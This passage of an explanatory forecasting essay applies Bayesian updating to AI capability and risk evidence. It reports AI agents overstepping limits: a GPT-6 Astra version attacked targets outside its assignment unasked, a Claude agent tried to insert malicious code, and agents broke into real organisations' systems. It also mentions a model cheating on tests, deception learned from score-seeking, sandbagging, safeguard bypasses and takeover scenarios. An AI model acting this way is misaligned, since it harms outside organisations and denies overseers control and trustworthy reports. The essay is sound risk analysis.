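One reason is that a clock test checks a model's answer on only one version of each picture, while a robust classifier has to be right on every permitted version. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so there can be as many as $17^{3072}$ versions of it, a number with about 3,800 digits. Training on more photographs from the web improves a model's average accuracy but covers almost none of these versions.

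The attacker can also respond to each defence, which doesn't happen on an ordinary benchmark. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine newly published defences and defeated six completely and one partly.

Robust training is also expensive, and it lowers accuracy on normal pictures, which most customers care about more. Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger models and more data improve robustness only slowly, and they predicted a plateau near 90%. They estimated that people would level off there too, because some altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object.

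General-purpose models also have this problem. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) got models that accept images to produce harmful text by giving them altered pictures.

### The chance that each limit stands at the end of 2028

A simple way to combine the evidence is to start with the rate at which past limits have survived, convert it to odds, multiply by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and convert the result back to a probability. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the limit will stand than if it will fall. The ratios below are subjective estimates.

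For simple vision, the starting point is the survival estimate from six famous benchmarks, in which 46% of limits lasted two years:

| Consideration | Ratio | Chance that the limit stands |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 46% |
| The claim requires 95% on four kinds of question, not 90% on one benchmark | 2 | 63% |
| Scores on ClockBench and BabyVision rose quickly | 0.5 | 46% |
| Expectation errors mostly survived warnings and reasoning | 1.5 | 56% |
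| Encoders kept the needed detail, and developers can make and mark such questions automatically | 0.5 | 39% |

So the limit is somewhat more likely to be overcome than to last. Halving any one ratio would lower the estimate to 24%, and doubling it would raise the estimate to 56%. A good CounterCount score from a late-2026 model with reasoning and image tools would lower the estimate more than another rise in ClockBench scores, because altered objects seem to be the hardest of the four kinds.

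The robustness claim is that no classifier will reach 90% on the CIFAR-10 test by the end of 2028. New benchmarks are a poor reference class for this limit, because researchers have used this form of the test since about 2018. If a limit has a constant yearly rate of falling, and every rate is equally likely beforehand, then a limit that has stood for $T$ years will stand for $s$ more with probability $T/(T+s)$. Here $T$ is 8 and $s$ is 2, so the probability is 8/10, or 80%.

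| Consideration | Ratio | Chance that the limit stands |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 80% |
| At the 2022–2024 rate, the record would reach 90% only in 2031 | 3 | 92% |
| People may not get much above 90% themselves | 1.5 | 95% |
| The test is cheap to run and score, so AI research agents could work on it | 0.6 | 92% |

This estimate depends heavily on the 90% threshold. On the same trend, the record would reach about 86% by the end of 2028, so a claim that no classifier will reach 80% would probably be wrong.

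## What evidence would justify more or less concern

If models learn to read clocks by the end of 2028, hardly anyone will be worse off. The end of a limit is a reason for concern only if the new ability could do serious harm, and even then the risk depends on five questions:

1. What can the system do?
2. What does it tend to do, especially when it could gain by breaking a rule?
3. Who can use it?
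4. How well do its safeguards work?
5. How much time do people have to respond?

Higher scores mean models can do more, and a steep trend means the next dangerous ability may arrive before anyone has prepared for the last one. Scores alone are weak evidence of how a model tends to behave. GPT-5.6 Sol was very capable and cheated unusually often, but a more capable model could also follow instructions better. Access to these abilities depends on what developers release, to whom and at what price.

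Safeguards can improve while abilities grow. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way round the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the later model's, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

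Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile group can do serious damage with a new model only if the model is capable of the attack (50%), the group can get access to it (40%), the safeguards fail (30%) and defenders respond too late (50%). Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the chance of damage is 3%. If testing confirms that the model is capable, the chance rises to 6%. If fast progress also raises the chance of a late response to 80%, it becomes 9.6%. Further proof of the same ability can't raise it further, but safeguards that fail only 10% of the time would lower it to 3.2%.

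### Bayes' rule and one update

Multiplying odds by likelihood ratios, as in the estimates for vision, is an application of Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$, its odds form is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a security manager gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that, by the end of 2027, a model on public sale will let an untrained person break into an ordinary company's network. A new model is about to attempt an attack on a simulated network. She thinks it has a 60% chance of succeeding if her hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio for a success is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Her odds before the test are 30 to 70, or 0.43. A success would multiply them by 3, to 1.29, which is a probability of 56%.

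A failure has a likelihood ratio of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and would lower her belief to 18%. She gives the model a 32% chance of succeeding overall, so the average of her two possible beliefs is $0.32 \times 56\% + 0.68 \times 18\% \approx 30\%$, which is her starting belief. This average always equals the starting belief, so if a success would make someone more worried, a failure must make them at least slightly less worried. Anyone who would become more worried after either result has made a mistake. It helps to write down in advance what both results would mean.

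The hardest number to estimate is usually the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is false. An impressive demonstration may fit a fear perfectly and still have a likelihood ratio near 1, because it would have happened even if the fear were unfounded.

### Five linked gains, and a test at its ceiling

Suppose a new model sets records on five benchmarks, and each record alone would have a likelihood ratio of 3. The combined effect depends on how closely the results are linked:

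| Relation between the five results | Combined ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 243 | 99% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | About 3.7 | 61% |
| A single cause produces all five | 3 | 56% |

The middle row uses the formula for the effective number of cases, under which five results with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2. Gains from a single release usually come from the same training run, so five of them are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five. One check is to ask how surprising the fifth record would have been to someone who already knew about the other four.

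When models score near the maximum on a test, their scores can't show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. If both score 98% on a test of hacking skills, the new model could be equally skilled or far more skilled. Either would score 98%, so the result is almost no evidence for one over the other. A low score can justify less concern, but only if a dangerous model would have scored higher. This requires testers to draw out the model's full ability, and a model that isn't deliberately underperforming.

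### Thresholds that developers set in advance

Leading developers specify in advance which abilities call for stronger precautions. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, the highest cyber level is Critical, which includes models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the level below, in February 2026, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. The main open questions about Astra are who can get access to the full version and how well the refusals hold up.

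In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups cause biological harm. However, it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two conditions. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than, for example, more computing power. Rodriguez explains that by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August Anthropic said it hadn't reached the threshold. By early November it was telling prospective investors that it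 "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the rate of progress has doubled. METR also cautions that progress may have been unusually slow just before the speed-up. If it was, double that rate could still be less than double the fastest earlier rate.

Sarma and colleagues propose a different trigger, the point at which AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and "leading" may not mean the same as "substantially automating".

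An announcement that a model has crossed a threshold is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. A developer with a product to sell may delay announcing a crossing, and a cautious one may announce it early. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High partly as a precaution.

### Cyber tests by the AI Security Institute

AISI's results have the advantage of not coming from developers testing their own models. In 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans, was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that newer models were above that trend.

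A test of GPT-6 Astra in September also measured what the model tends to do. TNW reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that an early version, without being asked, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs by tampering with software the targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

Part of that difference may reflect ability, since a weaker model could attempt the same attack and fail. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, so the result doesn't measure how often Astra would do this with its safeguards on. The test took place in a simulation, which may not have had defenders who would notice and respond to an attack. But the problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Paul Christiano has cited another AISI test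 in which a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Models do well on written biology tests, but making a dangerous virus also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether AI provides that skill. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

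Those percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%. For the same reason, the result isn't strong evidence against a doubling. It is about 2.5 times as probable if AI made no difference as if AI doubled the rate, so someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 30% would lower it to about 15%.

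The trial's other results are less reassuring. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and in a combined analysis, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also dated from mid-2025. The trial is therefore modest reassurance about those models and weak evidence about those of late 2026.

### What the 2026 incidents add

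During tests in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real outside organisations. The agents' developers had not intended this and in some cases took days or months to discover it.

These incidents are evidence about agents' tendencies and developers' safeguards, which benchmark scores barely measure. They show that agents can seriously overstep their limits while pursuing an assigned goal, and that some developers' containment failed. A rising count of incidents would be harder to interpret, because companies also run far more agents than they did a year ago and look harder for incidents. A rate per million runs would be much more useful, but it would require common rules for what counts as an incident.

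In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano compares OpenAI's July incident to an attempted AI takeover. He says the main differences are that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take full control. An incident in which agents did either would be much stronger evidence for his view than another break-in to improve a test score.

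Here is what would count in each direction for all of these indicators:

| Indicator | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | Criminals bypass a Critical model's safeguards and carry out a serious attack | A year of wide use and determined outside testing with no such bypass |
| Biological threshold | Outside experts find that a model can help to design new weapons | Experts with full access, and safeguards off, find no useful help |
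| AI-research threshold | Anthropic's progress keeps speeding up, and rivals report the same | Progress returns to its old rate although AI does more of the research |
| AISI cyber tests | Models beat active defenders, or attack unasked with safeguards on | Unrequested attacks become rarer as models get stronger |
| Novice trial | A repeat with current models shows a clear benefit | A much larger repeat shows none |
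| Incidents | Agents resist people who try to stop them, or the rate per run rises | The rate per run falls while reporting improves |

### The forecast revisions of November 2026

METR's study of Anthropic led several prominent forecasters to revise their views within weeks. Their earlier revisions help to put these in proportion:

| Date | Forecaster | Subject | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in its previous model |
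| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | From late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Timelines in general | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Eli Lifland | AI that can take over AI research | From about 2030 to 2027 |
| November 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI takeover within a year | From 4% in September to roughly 10% |

The first three rows come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and from Lifland and colleagues. The forecasters have revised their forecasts in both directions, which is a good sign, since forecasts that always move the same way are probably lagging behind the evidence.

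Zvi quotes November forecasts from the AI Futures Project, whose members now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They had expected benchmark trends to slow, if anything, and Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one they saw at only about 4%.

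Moderate evidence can move a median by three years. If Lifland had given a 25% chance to arrival by the end of 2027 (an invented figure), a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise it to 50%. The project's members call METR's study their biggest single source, so a finding that the study overstated AI's contribution should move them back towards later dates. So should evidence that models still can't choose good research directions, since the members see choosing them as the main thing people still contribute.

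Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but thinks it came late, because the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. If the result was that predictable, forecasters should already have made most of that change. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Christiano's risk estimate is less precise than the headlines suggest. In September, in Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In November, in Patel (2026), *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, he called the one-year risk of a takeover "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A move from 4% to 10% would imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. But his September figure was already closer to 10% than to 1% on a ratio scale,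 where the midpoint is 3.2%. He also says that such numbers are not based on any model or reference class.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems, along with METR's findings, changed the board member's view. He gives perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He also thinks that training models to seek high scores can teach them to deceive, that developers' security is too weak to prevent theft, and that no current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. By this reasoning, better security would lower the risk even if AI abilities kept growing, because companies could slow down without fearing that a rival would steal their work and race ahead. He expects security improvements to take at least months,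 and possibly six to 12.

Cotra's concern depends more on whether the acceleration compounds. She calculates that if each speed-up in research produces a larger one, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If progress at Anthropic stayed at about twice the old rate through mid-2027, that would be strong evidence against the extrapolation, while a further doubling would support it. According to Mother Jones, Cotra also thinks the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. OpenAI has since found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's.

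The November revisions are weaker evidence together than their number suggests, because they all rely on one study whose most informative evidence Anthropic redacted, and because the people involved talk to each other. Mother Jones notes that Christiano and Cotra are married.

The disagreement about compounding is also smaller than it sounds. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years above 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% to 20%, because he doubts AI can keep improving itself for long on a fixed supply of computing power. Evidence with a likelihood ratio between 4 and 9 would bring Erdil to 50%. A large gain in research efficiency at a company whose computing power had hardly grown might be strong enough evidence.

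### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they think this will take decades. Researchers first invent methods, then companies build applications, and then people and organisations must adopt them and change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to respond.

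They also doubt that making models refuse harmful requests can do much against misuse. A request for a polite email asking someone to open an attachment doesn't show whether the sender is a criminal. Much of the protection therefore has to come from other defenses, such as email filters and better-secured computers.

Higher benchmark scores should hardly affect confidence in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology, because they expect higher scores too. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and the AI 2027 team agreed that most benchmarks would probably saturate soon, and that AI would remain a normal technology unless much stronger AI arrived. Evidence that distinguishes the two views has to come from how AI is used. If hospitals, banks and power companies gave AI control of important decisions within a year or two of its becoming able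 to make them, that would be strong evidence against the theory of slow adoption. If such institutions changed only gradually despite years of strong models, that would support the theory.

AI companies are a difficult case for the theory because they can adopt their own models almost at once. If AI greatly sped up AI research inside a few companies, dangerous abilities could arrive long before the rest of the economy had adapted. METR's findings therefore challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's view more seriously than any benchmark record does, though a doubling that then levelled off would still fit it.

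### What would change Naam's and Marcus's minds

Naam trusts data from inside the laboratories more than benchmarks, so he should become more concerned if the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time starts growing as fast as METR's trend. If the gap between the two growth rates widens over the next year, that would strengthen his case. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed.

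Marcus compares people who extend METR's curve to parents who expect a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. In May 2026 he predicted that Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs AI can complete. A score of 20% or more would count against him, but a later model's success would not refute a prediction about Mythos. His broader position would be easier to test if he named a score that he expects no model to reach by a given date. Success rates of 95% or 99% on long tasks would answer his objection about reliability.

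Antena 3 reports that Marcus thinks AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but sees no credible way for it to cause human extinction soon. A successful biological trial might therefore worry him a great deal without bringing him closer to Christiano's view of a takeover.

### Sceptics and concerned forecasters who worked together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI could find evidence that would bring their views closer. It recruited 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read, debated and looked for cruxes, which are questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates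 of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates credited policymakers' and the public's growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, which bears on how well people will respond to that risk.

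One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many ordinary AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, which makes sense because both groups already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100.

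The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, with sceptics giving a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the concerned group 40%.

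In the institute's example, a sceptic at 1% might learn something that raises the estimate to 3.4%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Moving from the median sceptic's 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would take a likelihood ratio of about 208, or more than four such findings if they were independent. The institute warns that its crux questions probably aren't independent.

Sceptics in the study said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments, especially demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The 2026 incidents come closer to that than anything available in 2023. But agents that break into a website to do well on a test aren't clearly seeking power, so a sceptic could reasonably raise their estimate somewhat and still stay far below 20%. The sample was small, and the institute chose people for their opposing views, so the size of the gap is weak evidence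 of how much experts in general disagree.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' accuracy so far didn't help in choosing which camp to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Accuracy may still be relevant. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. Few of the resolved questions concerned AI's performance on tests, and someone could forecast those well and still misjudge how AI systems will behave or how governments will respond.

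More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts' judgement, but if it doesn't, the ratio will be only about 1.1 in favour of the superforecasters', because both groups thought it unlikely.
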